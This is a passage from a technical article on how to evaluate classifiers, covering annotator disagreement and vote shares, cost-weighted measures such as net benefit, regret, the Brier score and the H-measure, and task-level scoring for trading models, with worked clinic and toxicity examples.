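| A, majority labels | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 |
| B, majority labels | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A, vote shares | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.73 |
| B, vote shares | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

Classifier A matches every majority label, but B has the higher expected-count F1. By Lipton and colleagues' rule, the best threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1. Here that is half of 0.75, or 0.375, so labeling comments 3 and 4 positive, with their vote shares of 0.4, gives a higher F1.

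A still scores higher than B on expected accuracy, 76% to 68%, and 76% is the highest score possible for these comments. Evaluators who keep the votes therefore still have to choose which measure to use.

### How many votes are enough?

A vote share from five people is a rough estimate of what a larger group would say. If 40% of all potential annotators would call a comment toxic, a random sample of five will contain exactly two who do only 35% of the time. In 32% of samples, three or more will call it toxic, which reverses the majority. The standard error of the vote share is 0.22 with five votes and 0.05 with 100.

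*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta-Binomial correction for this problem. If k of N annotators vote "yes", the corrected share is (k + 1) / (N + 2), as if two more people had voted, one "yes" and one "no". Five "yes" votes out of five become 86% instead of 100%, and none out of five becomes 14% instead of zero.

The correction helps with contested comments but can make estimates worse when positives are rare. With five votes, it reduces the typical error from 22 to 16 percentage points when the true share is 40%, but increases it from 4 to 14 points when the true share is 1%. The formula starts by assuming that every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, which is far from true when most comments are harmless.

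For example, 1,000 comments might get three votes each, with 100 unanimously voted toxic and 900 unanimously voted harmless. A classifier that agrees with every annotator has an F1 of 1 on the raw vote shares. After the correction, each harmless comment counts as 0.2 of a positive, so the 900 harmless comments add 180 false negatives, and F1 falls to 0.44. Estimating the usual spread of vote shares from the data, instead of assuming that all shares are equally likely, would avoid most of this drop.

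Hakimi and colleagues studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Their 1,200 evaluation comments had three to six votes each, and 21.7% had a majority for "anti-immigrant". They built classifiers on four language models and trained them on either 3,800 comments labelled by people or about 25,000 labelled by GPT-5.2. With one of the four models, macro F1 was 0.726 after training on human labels and 0.771 after training on GPT-5.2 labels. Against the corrected vote shares, the scores were 0.600 and 0.632. Most of the comments had only three votes, so some of the drop probably comes from the correction itself.

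They conclude that the ranking does not depend on majority voting. That holds for the GPT-5.2 labels with all four language models, but not for labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With two of the four language models, the classifier trained on human labels ranked ahead when scored against majority labels but behind when scored against the corrected shares. None of these gaps exceeded 0.015, so neither ranking is reliable.

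They also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's reliability from agreement with the others and weights the votes accordingly. It gave 0.714 and 0.771, close to the majority-label results. But the method assumes that every comment has one true label, so it treats a consistent dissenter as unreliable. It therefore suits label noise better than differences of opinion.

### Scoring against individual annotators

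Vote shares show how many annotators chose each label, but not which ones. The third Learning With Disagreements competition therefore had a second task, in which systems predicted each annotator's label. One dataset contained 18,778 exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, with about five votes each on whether the reply was ironic. The winning system got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always predicting the most common label. No other system was significantly better than that baseline.

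The same system did better at predicting how the votes would split, with a Manhattan distance of 0.422 against 0.518 for the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that individual labels were hard to predict because there were so many annotators (506). On the VariErr sentence pairs, which have only four annotators, the best system's error rate was 12.4%, against 34.5% for the baseline, though the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions about new people.

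Personal predictions are useful when each reader can have a separate filter. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* examined Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw. When Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed. Setting a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy per individual by 86%.

A platform sometimes has to make a single decision for everyone, such as whether to remove a comment. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed an early way to score such decisions by comparing each one with every annotator's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. Using primary labels removes slips and passing changes of mind but keeps stable differences of opinion.

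The method starts with how often people contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. If each answer has a probability f of differing from the person's primary label, two answers differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives:

f = [1 − √(1 − 2r)] / 2

If 18% of repeated answers differ, f is 10%. For a two-class task, the corrected share is (q − f) / (1 − 2f), with negative values set to zero. A vote share of 40% becomes 37.5%, 20% becomes 12.5%, and 10% becomes zero. The developer draws new labels from the corrected shares and calculates any standard measure against them. If the data contain no repeated questions, Gordon and colleagues estimate f from how well patterns across annotators predict each person's answers.

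Reported AUCs for classifiers on Jigsaw's toxicity task had reached 0.95. Gordon and colleagues tested an "oracle" that always gives the majority label and found that even its AUC was only 0.73 against the primary labels. Scoring against primary labels made little difference for classic tasks such as object recognition.

The paper describes the oracle's score as the highest any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy but not of AUC, because the oracle gives only yes-or-no answers. On the five comments, the majority labels have an AUC of 0.76 against the individual votes, while ranking the comments by vote share gives 0.85. The 0.73 figure therefore makes the toxicity task look harder than it is.

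### Matching opinion and deciding well

Gordon and colleagues also made the main objection to soft-label measures, which is that a model can reproduce the spread of opinion perfectly and still lead to decisions that many people reject. Kang and Mussmann similarly object in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) that these measures assess calibration rather than the quality of decisions. Comment 2 has a vote share of 0.6, so a score of 0.45 fits the votes much better than a score of 0.95. But at a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.45 leaves the comment up against the majority's wishes, while 0.95 removes it.

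Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy penalises honest uncertainty. When annotators split 60–40 on a label, they consider a model that reports 60% confidence more valuable than one that reports complete certainty. That is a good reason to prefer the first model when a person will read the probability or the threshold may change. It matters less if the platform acts on a fixed threshold and nobody sees the score.

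Kang and Mussmann's answer is to grade decisions but attach a cost to each case. With votes, they calculate:

Δ = ln[(yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1)]

The sign of Δ gives the preferred decision, and its size gives the cost of getting that decision wrong. Normalized excess cost (NEC) is the total cost of the cases the model gets wrong divided by the total cost of all cases. It runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. If every case has the same cost, NEC equals the ordinary error rate.

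In the five-comment example, the two unanimous comments each have a cost of 1.79 and the three contested ones each have a cost of 0.29. A classifier that gets only comment 1 wrong and one that gets only comment 2 wrong both have an error rate of 20%, but the first has an NEC of 40% and the second has an NEC of 6%.

Costs can also come from other sources. Kang and Mussmann used votes for toxic comments and for photographs of injured turkeys, the distance from a blood-pressure limit for hypertension, and a language model's confidence ratings for photographs of wild and cultivated plants:

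| Task | Error rate | NEC |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Injured turkeys | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Hypertension | 21.7% | 14.8% |
| Wild or cultivated plants | 11.7% | 10.4% |

Most mistakes on toxic comments were therefore in cases where the annotators also disagreed. The measure rarely changes which model looks best, since its rank correlation with the error rate was about 0.95 to 0.98. Using the costs in training did not consistently help either. Weighting examples by cost reduced NEC by 14.5% for the turkeys but increased it by 6.6% for the plants.

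A model can also get a good NEC by ignoring a rare class. One failed training method produced a model with an NEC of 97.3%, which put nearly all the comments in one class, evidently "toxic". Reversing all its decisions would give an NEC of 2.7%, so a model that almost never flagged a comment would score about the same. That is not far from the 1.8% in the table and better than the 3.3% of another model that Kang and Mussmann trained normally.

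On this task, they found almost no correlation (0.02) between rankings by NEC and by F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. They present this as a warning about F2, because the toxic comments tended to be the contested ones, so errors on them had low costs. If missing those comments does real harm, the warning applies to NEC instead.

The underlying problem is that NEC still treats the majority's answer as the right decision, so in the example of the 100 comments about religion, never flagging anything would have an NEC of zero. Disagreement also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do. A veiled threat that only two of five people recognise may be more dangerous than an insult that everyone recognises. Kang and Mussmann accept that costs based on actual consequences can replace those based on votes.

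### Whose votes should count?

All these methods depend on who voted. Hakimi and colleagues had six annotators, most of them white and all living in Germany, and had not screened them for political views. In the main round of labelling, one annotator marked 37% of comments as anti-immigrant and another marked 16%. The gap was larger on some topics, such as welfare and economic competition, where the same two annotators marked 65% and 18% of comments. Replacing one of these two could noticeably change the vote shares.

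Singh and colleagues treat the distribution of annotators' votes as the correct target when the disagreement is legitimate. But a panel's votes represent public opinion only if its members resemble the public, and a developer may have good reason to want a different panel. If the two people who find comment 3 toxic belong to the group it mocks and the other three don't, a panel of three group members and two outsiders would probably label it toxic, even if nobody changed their mind.

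Deciding which votes to exclude also takes judgement. One of Ohman and Koufakou's annotators labelled only 184 of the 1,677 sentences. Her agreement with the other annotators was about 0.08 on macro F1 when her blanks were counted as "no emotion", but between 0.38 and 0.40 on the sentences she did label. Ohman and Koufakou treated the blanks as missing, which kept the labels she gave without counting the blanks as votes for "no emotion".

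Dissent is hard to interpret because some annotators dissent much more often than others. When four of Pastor and Oostdijk's five annotators agreed, the chance that the fifth voted against them ranged from 1.4% to 16.5%, depending on the annotator. Pastor and Oostdijk propose testing whether a model's errors occur mainly on votes that are unusual for the person who cast them, but they accept that an unusual vote isn't necessarily a mistake.

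Kang and Mussmann warn that a case may be contested only because the panel includes few people from the affected group, and that developers could then dismiss errors on it as "low-cost". They recommend recruiting a diverse panel, reporting its composition, and checking whether panelists disagree most on cases involving particular groups.

Gordon and other researchers developed "jury learning", a system that lets content moderators choose which kinds of annotator a model's decisions should reflect. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the full set of annotators, and that this changed 14% of toxicity decisions. A test based on the original majority labels could count those changes as errors, even though the moderators chose the juries deliberately.

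## How is a measure derived from the decision the model serves?

Annotators' votes can show that a case is contested, but not how much harm a wrong decision about it would do. A clinic needs to know the harm, because every flag leads to an action. Suppose each flagged patient gets a second examination, which costs 50 units in money, time and worry, while an untreated disease costs 1,000. The examination costs the same whether or not it finds anything:

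| | Examine again | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased eye | 50 | 1,000 |
| Healthy eye | 50 | 0 |

### The cost ratio and regret

Let p be the probability that an eye is diseased. Examining it again costs 50 and doing nothing costs 1,000p on average, so the examination is worthwhile when p is above 50 / 1,000, or 5%. This break-even probability is the cost ratio, c = C / L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss from failing to act on a positive case. A clinic with calibrated scores should therefore use c as its threshold. Prevalence doesn't appear in the rule because calibrated scores already reflect it.

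Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use this kind of cost table, which they trace to a 1922 paper on weather warnings, to compare the common measures. Even a perfect classifier would have to pay for 100 examinations, so they count only the avoidable costs, which they call regret. A false alarm wastes 50. A miss costs 1,000 instead of 50, which is 950 too much. The clinic's 495 false alarms and 20 misses therefore waste 24,750 + 19,000 = 43,750. Dividing by L and by the number of cases, N, gives:

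Regret = [c × FP + (1 − c) × FN] / N = 0.0044

When c is 1/2, both kinds of error have the same weight and regret is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2 × regret. Anyone who chooses a model by accuracy therefore assumes that acting is half as bad as missing a positive. Flores and colleagues apply this to prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can kill and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. In that setting, choosing by accuracy means counting erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death.

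Changing the relative weight of misses and false alarms can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. In Camacho's simulation with 1% positives, never flagging made far fewer errors than the classifier. When Camacho counted each miss as 100 false alarms, which makes c about 1%, the classifier did better than never flagging, and lowering its threshold improved it further. With the same weights, the clinic's classifier has a weighted error total of 2,495, compared with 10,000 for never flagging.

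Balanced accuracy implicitly sets c to the prevalence, which weights each error in inverse proportion to the size of its class. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objects to both this weighting and equal weighting because people choose them for convenience, without considering how serious the errors are.

### Net benefit

Net benefit expresses the same costs as a gain over doing nothing:

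Net benefit = TP / N − (FP / N) × c / (1 − c)

At a cost ratio of 5%, the odds c / (1 − c) are 1 to 19. Finding one diseased eye saves 950 and 19 false alarms waste 950, so they cancel out. The clinic's net benefit is 0.0080 − 0.0495 / 19 = +0.0054. If the examination cost 200 instead of 50, c would be 20%, four false alarms would cancel out one diseased eye, and the net benefit would be −0.0044.

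| Cost ratio | Clinic's current flags | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.0080 | +0.0090 | 0 |
| 1% | +0.0075 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | +0.0054 | −0.0421 | 0 |
| 13.9% | 0 | −0.1500 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.0044 | −0.2375 | 0 |

At 5%, the flags are worth as much as finding 54 diseased eyes per 10,000 with no false alarms. At 20%, the clinic would do better to ignore them and examine nobody. Net benefit reaches zero at 13.9%, the classifier's precision, because examining the flagged group then costs exactly as much as it saves. The flags also stop being useful when c is below 0.21%, the disease rate among unflagged eyes (20 of 9,425), because the clinic should then examine everyone. The classifier's accuracy, F1 and AUC are the same in every row of the table, so they don't show that its flags are useful only when c is between 0.21% and 13.9%.

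Net benefit also equals π − regret / (1 − c), so the two measures rank models identically at any single cost ratio. At c = 1/2, the clinic's net benefit is −0.0415, which means its accuracy is 4.15 percentage points lower than that of never flagging.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the cost ratio, alongside the lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* traces the method to a 2006 paper by Vickers and Elkin. The threshold usually moves with c along the curve, whereas the clinic's flags stay fixed in the table above. With calibrated scores, a clinic facing a cost ratio of 20% would flag only eyes with at least a 20% chance of disease, so its net benefit would not be negative. A curve that falls clearly below zero is therefore a sign of poor calibration.

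Net benefit can help when a model ranks patients well but has inaccurate probabilities. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. The Sunnybrook model had a higher AUC than the other (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model to use, but a decision curve shows the combined effect of ranking and calibration at the threshold where the doctor would order a biopsy.

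Like the other measures, net benefit is an estimate. The clinic's net benefit of +0.0054 has a standard error of about 0.0009, almost all of it from chance variation in the number of diseased eyes found.

### Averaging over cost ratios

A developer may have to choose a model before anyone knows the cost ratio, or for users whose cost ratios differ. One solution is to average regret over many cost ratios, as the Brier score does. It is the mean squared difference between the model's score and the label, with positives coded as 1 and negatives as 0.

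Consider a healthy eye with a score of s. A clinic that uses c as its threshold examines this eye needlessly whenever c is below s, with a regret of c. If all cost ratios from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the average regret is the integral of c from 0 to s, or s²/2. A clinic misses a diseased eye with the same score whenever c is above s, with a regret of 1 − c, and the average is (1 − s)²/2. Both results are half the squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average regret. (Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two when they state this theorem, but their proof includes it.)

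Log loss is cross-entropy with labels of 0 or 1. It also averages regret, but with a weight of 1 / [c(1 − c)], which is greatest when c is near 0 or 1. The Brier score gives cost ratios from 1% to 10% ten times as much total weight as those from 0.1% to 1%, while log loss gives the two ranges almost equal weight. Log loss is therefore better suited than the Brier score to tasks where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

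Brier scores are hard to interpret when positives are rare. At the clinic's prevalence of 1%, giving every eye a score of zero yields a Brier score of 0.0100, which looks excellent because lower is better. Giving every eye a score of 1% yields 0.0099. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends comparing models only on the same population and including the constant prevalence forecast as a baseline. The Brier skill score includes this baseline. It equals 1 − Brier / [π(1 − π)], where π is the prevalence, and is 0 for the baseline and 1 for a perfect forecast. A Brier score of 0.10 at a prevalence of 20% gives a skill score of 37.5%, so the model removes 37.5% of the baseline's regret.

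### Hand's objection to AUC

AUC also averages regret, but Hand showed that the model being tested determines the weights. For calibrated scores:

AUC = 1 − average regret / [2π(1 − π)]

The formula for AUC averages over cost ratios drawn from the model's own scores. Of the 10,000 cases, 9,000 have a 2% chance of being positive and 1,000 have a 40% chance. A model that scores each case at its true probability has an AUC of 0.81, which the formula gives by putting 90% of the weight on a cost ratio of 2% and 10% on a cost ratio of 40%. A model that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of case scores them all at 5.8%, the overall positive rate, so the formula puts all the weight on that cost ratio.

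Hand calls AUC incoherent as a measure of classification performance because it can weigh the same error differently for different models, though the harm of a missed disease doesn't depend on which model missed it. He compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, weights cost ratios the same way for every model. For each cost ratio, it finds the threshold with the lowest regret. It then takes the weighted average of these regrets and rescales it so that 0 means no separation between the classes and 1 means perfect separation. Ideally, researchers should choose the weights from their knowledge of the problem. As a default, Hand suggests a Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks at c = 1/2 and falls symmetrically to zero at 0 and 1.

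AUC and the H-measure can rank models differently in practice. Hand fitted two models to a small set of bank customers with good or bad outcomes. One used age, children, other dependents and telephone ownership, and the other used home value, mortgage balance and regular payments. The second had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567), but the first had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were very weak and Hand gives no margins of error, so the example shows only that such disagreement is possible.

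The default weights are a poor choice for rare diseases because Beta(2,2) gives only 0.7% of its weight to cost ratios below 5%, where the clinic's decisions are likely to be. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a new default that peaks at the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, it raises that share to about 9%. However, a disease's rarity doesn't determine the cost of missing a case, so the new default doesn't remove the need to consider costs either. The H-measure also ignores calibration, because it assumes that users will find the best threshold even if the scores are miscalibrated.

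Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, since users may not know how to find it and the best threshold on one dataset may not be best on the next. Suppose instead that users draw a case at random and adopt its score as the threshold, while the cost ratio is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The expected loss is then:

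2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²] / 2

The weights on cost ratios are now the same for every model, so AUC is coherent. Flach and colleagues add that the H-measure is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve. They also argue that Beta(2,2) is no less arbitrary than equal weights.

The mathematics is sound, but few users would choose a threshold at random. A random threshold flags half of all patients on average, which would be disastrous in the clinic however well the model ranked them. At a prevalence of 1%, even a perfect ranking then has an expected loss of 0.49, while never flagging anyone has a loss of 0.01.

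Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate*, accept that AUC can be coherent when users must flag a fixed share of cases. For example, a fraud team that can investigate 2% of payments will need a different threshold for each model. But if the share is unknown, using AUC means treating every share as equally likely, from almost no payments to almost all of them. Hand and Anagnostopoulos doubt that this is ever realistic.

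*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) unifies these results by matching each measure to a way of setting the threshold. Accuracy corresponds to a fixed threshold, the Brier score to a threshold equal to the cost ratio, and AUC to flagging a chosen share of cases. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) advise developers to choose the threshold method that fits what they know about the conditions of use, then compare the models' expected losses. The dispute over coherence is therefore largely about whether costs or capacity will determine the threshold.

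### Restricting the range of cost ratios

The Brier score has a different fault: it gives most of its weight to cost ratios that nobody would use. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer does not need to know how a model performs when the threshold c is 70%. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, tested the score in four common clinical situations and found that it was a poor measure of clinical value in each.

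Flores and colleagues repeated the simulation with a million cases and a prevalence of 20%. These are four of the eight strategies they compared:

| Strategy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Average regret measure, 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
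| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

Lower is better in the first and last columns. The Brier score strongly favours the specific test and ranks treating no one above the sensitive test. At a cost ratio of 5%, however, the specific test is worse than treating everyone.

Flores and colleagues accept the objection but draw a different conclusion from it. They keep the Brier score's method of averaging regret and restrict it to a plausible range of cost ratios, from a to b. This requires only that scores below a count as a and scores above b count as b. If the range is 5–20%, a score of 60% becomes 20%, because a doctor would treat the patient at every cost ratio in the range either way. The average regret is then:

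[Brier score of the clipped scores − Brier score of the clipped labels] / [2(b − a)]

In the simulation, this measure ranked the eight strategies in almost the same order as net benefit at 5%. Only treating everyone ranked differently, because it is nearly as good as the best strategy at 5% but worthless at 20%.

Averaging net benefit over the range instead would give slightly different results, because its unit is the value of finding one positive, L − C, which shrinks as the cost of acting, C, rises. Average regret holds L, the loss from an untreated case, constant.

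Flores and colleagues tried the restricted measures on tamoxifen, a drug offered to some women to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers compared two logistic regressions, one of which included breast density, with two versions of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. They adapted the second version to a 2% threshold during training.

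| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Restricted Brier | Restricted log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, adapted to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The adapted model was clearly the worst on the full Brier score and log loss, but the best by 18% and 20% when the measures covered only cost ratios from 1.66% to 3%. Moderate changes to those limits didn't change the ranking.

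The reversal shows that the range matters, but it is weaker evidence that the adapted model is good. The comparison doesn't include treating everyone or treating no one. The other three models also have identical restricted scores to three digits, which could happen if they all recommended the same action for nearly every woman within that range. If so, recalibrating them might remove much of the adapted model's lead.

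### Two questions for choosing a measure

Flores and colleagues reduce the choice of measure to two questions. The first is whether users can decide each case separately or can flag only a fixed number of cases, K. The second is whether developers know the threshold or K when they choose the model.

| | Each case decided separately | Only the top K cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the top K |
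| Uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably over a plausible range | AUC or AUPRC |

Accuracy belongs in the top-left cell because it is net benefit with c fixed at 1/2. Sequences of linked decisions, where one action changes the cases that come next, don't fit either column.

When K is fixed, the cost ratio has no effect on which model is best. If P is the number of positives, flagging K cases produces K − TP false alarms and P − TP misses, so the total regret is:

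c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

Only the number of true positives differs between models, so precision, recall and net benefit among the top K all give the same ranking. The cost ratio still determines whether users should fill their quota. If the clinic had time for 575 examinations and a cost ratio of 20%, doing all 575 would be worse than doing none.

*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026), a benchmark for investors, tests how well models predict which products launched on the website Product Hunt belong to companies that will raise a major funding round within 18 months. Only 0.78% do. Because analysts have limited time, the benchmark reports precision among the top 50, 100 and 200 predictions. Ihlamur and colleagues justify these cutoffs by noting that 50 to 200 featured products appear each week. But the test set contains 13,468 launches from several years, so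 picking the best 50 is much more selective than reviewing one week's launches.

The benchmark's main score is F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Ihlamur and colleagues argue for it because a false lead wastes scarce time, while investors can find a missed company in other ways. However, F0.5 doesn't fix a cost ratio. By the same reasoning as for F1, the threshold that maximises it is 0.8 times the highest attainable F0.5. The leading model scored 0.284 on validation data and 0.097 on test data. If those were its highest attainable scores, the thresholds would be 23% and 8%, which means accepting about three false leads per success on validation data and twelve on test data, even though an analyst's time is worth the same in both cases.

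To see which measures researchers use, Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, on machine learning; FAccT, on fairness and accountability; and CHIL, on health. The percentages refer to papers with two-class classifiers:

| Measure | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUC | – | – | 78.8% |
| AUPRC | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

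Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. Flores and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly use measures suited to known thresholds or fixed quotas, although most real decisions are made separately and have uncertain thresholds.

The survey supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A stronger language model and a few manual checks confirmed the counts of accuracy, AUC and AUPRC. The stronger model's results also suggested that most decisions were separate, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary because judging it required more complex reasoning. The first round's list of permitted answers omitted the Brier score and net benefit, so the survey may have undercounted them.

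### What contradictory labels do to these measures

Under a proper scoring rule, the model that reports the true probabilities has the best expected score, even when outcomes are random. If an input is positive with probability q, a score of s has an expected squared error of q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s², which is lowest when s = q. No model can reach an expected error of zero when outcomes are random.

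In the example with two kinds of case, the best possible model was no more accurate than never flagging, but its Brier score and net benefit both show that it is useful. Its Brier score is 0.0416, clearly better than the 0.0546 of a constant forecast of 5.8%. At a cost ratio of 20%, it flags the 1,000 high-risk cases and has a net benefit of (400 − 600 / 4) / 10,000 = +0.025.

Wrong labels bias these measures. Suppose again that graders mislabel 20% of the clinic's diseased eyes and 1% of its healthy ones. Of the 575 flagged eyes, about 69 are then labelled diseased instead of 80. Net benefit at a cost ratio of 5% falls from 0.0054 to 0.0042, and the classifier appears useless above a ratio of 12.0% instead of 13.9%. Wrong labels can also make a policy look better than it is. Here they raise labelled prevalence to 1.79%, so examining everyone appears worthwhile up to a cost ratio of 1.79%,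 when the true limit is 1%.

A proper scoring rule rewards the model that best predicts the labels, whether or not the labels are right. With these error rates, that model gives a score of 1% to an eye that is certainly healthy and 80% to one that is certainly diseased. A clinic with a cost ratio below 1% would therefore examine everyone, including patients the model could have ruled out.

If mistakes within each class are random and their rates are known, one can correct the counts. The expected number of "diseased" labels among the flags is 0.80 × TP + 0.01 × FP. With 575 flags and 68.95 such labels on average, TP is (68.95 − 5.75) / 0.79 = 80. When people disagree about what counts as positive, one can instead use vote shares as fractional counts or set costs case by case.

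### Unknown and disputed costs

Net benefit requires only the ratio between the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm. Their individual values are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure, according to *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation*. A doctor can often estimate the ratio by asking how many needless examinations are worth accepting to find one diseased eye. An answer of 19 means a cost ratio of 5%.

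A range is easier to agree on than a single number. Flores and colleagues suggest asking at what point the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and at what point no patient would demand more certainty before acting. Hand's weights require a distribution over cost ratios, which few doctors could specify or defend.

The reasons for choosing a range of thresholds still have to be about the consequences of the decision. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* evaluates a model for predicting bleeding after tonsil surgery at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, on the grounds that these are above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8–3.5% but below the point where failing to intervene would be unreasonable. Only the second reason is about consequences. Closer monitoring might be cheap enough to be worthwhile at a risk of 2%, while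 a drug with serious side effects might not be worthwhile at 10%.

Sometimes people understand the consequences but value them differently. Two patients with the same cancer risk may disagree about how much a treatment's side effects matter, and both can be right about their own case. In criminal sentencing, people disagree about how to weigh wrongful imprisonment against wrongful release, and a single decision has to apply to everyone. Hand writes that the values of these costs "must come from outside the mathematics". Averaging over a range of values doesn't settle the dispute, since somebody has to choose the range.

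A decision curve can at least show whether the dispute affects the choice of model. At its more sensitive setting, the clinic's second classifier finds more patients than the first classifier's 80, but raises 99 extra false alarms for each additional patient. That is worthwhile only if c is below 1%. Two doctors who put c at 3% and 8% should therefore both choose the first classifier. If they put it at 0.5% and 3%, they need different classifiers, and more test data won't resolve the disagreement.

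## When do good label scores fail to produce good results on the task?

Net benefit scores decisions separately and adds up the results. That suits the clinic, because examining one patient again doesn't change the next patient's photograph. Trading, driving and training a language model involve long chains of linked decisions, and a model that matches its held-out labels well can still perform the whole task badly. A task-level measure turns the model's outputs into actions and scores the result, for example by counting completed trades or finished journeys.

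### Why label scores and task results come apart

Errors that count equally in a label score can have very different consequences. A spread-trading company takes the other side of its clients' bets on prices and must accept every order, so it tries to hedge against the clients most likely to win. In *Can Deep Learning Predict Risky Retail Investors?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to find those clients and also judged it by the profit from hedging against them. Suppose nine such clients would win $1,000 each and a tenth would win $100,000. A classifier that misses only the tenth has a recall of 90% but costs the company $100,000, while one that finds only the tenth has a recall of 10% and costs it $9,000. Of the 20 earlier deep-learning studies in finance that Yang and colleagues compare, only eight simulated profits.

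A model's actions also change what it sees next. In a recorded driving test, the frames follow the human driver's steering, whatever the model predicts. On the road, a small steering error by the model leads to an unfamiliar view, which may cause a larger error. Even without that feedback, rare mistakes become likely over a long drive. A model with a 1% chance of crashing at each junction gets through 100 junctions only 37% of the time.

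When several actions are equally good, a bad action can get a better label score than any of them. In the earlier example, half the drivers pass a fallen tree on the left and half on the right. If each path is one metre from the trunk, a model that always passes on the left matches the label exactly half the time and is two metres off otherwise, so its mean squared error is 2. A model that drives into the tree is always one metre off, so its mean squared error is 1. Both models have a mean absolute error of 1.

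The timing of an error can matter as much as its size, and share trading shows this most clearly.

### Counting trades instead of forecasts

Briola, Bartolucci and Aste (2024), in *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting*, tested DeepLOB, a neural network, on 15 NASDAQ stocks from 2017 to 2019. The network uses the last 100 updates of a stock's order book to forecast the mid-price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. The label is "up" if the mid-price is at least one cent higher after 10, 50 or 100 more updates, "down" if it is at least one cent lower, and "stable" otherwise. For Bank of America, about 94% of the ten-update test labels were "stable". A model that always forecast "stable" would be about 94% accurate but would never signal a trade.

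Briola and colleagues convert forecasts into trades with a simple rule. The first "down" opens a short position, which is a bet that the price will fall. The trader holds it through any "stable" forecasts. The next "up" closes it and opens a long position, a bet on a rise, which the next "down" closes in turn. Opening a position and later closing it makes one transaction. The measure uses three counts:

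- PT, the potential transactions, which the rule would make if it followed the true labels
- TT, the total transactions, which it makes when it follows the forecasts
- CT, the correct transactions, which appear in both lists

The score is p = CT / (PT + TT − CT). Subtracting CT makes each matched trade count only once in the denominator.

Briola and colleagues call p the probability of executing a correct transaction, but it measures how much the two lists overlap. If there are 100 potential trades and the model makes 20 and gets 10 right, half of its trades are correct but p is 10/110, or 9%. An F1 calculated from the same counts would be 2CT / (PT + TT), which equals 2p / (1 + p), so it would always rank models in the same order as p. So p differs from ordinary F1 mainly because it counts trades instead of individual forecasts.

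Two invented sequences from the paper show how much that matters. D, S and U stand for down, stable and up:

| | Steps 1 to 13 |
|---|---|
| True labels | D D U U U U D D S D U U U |
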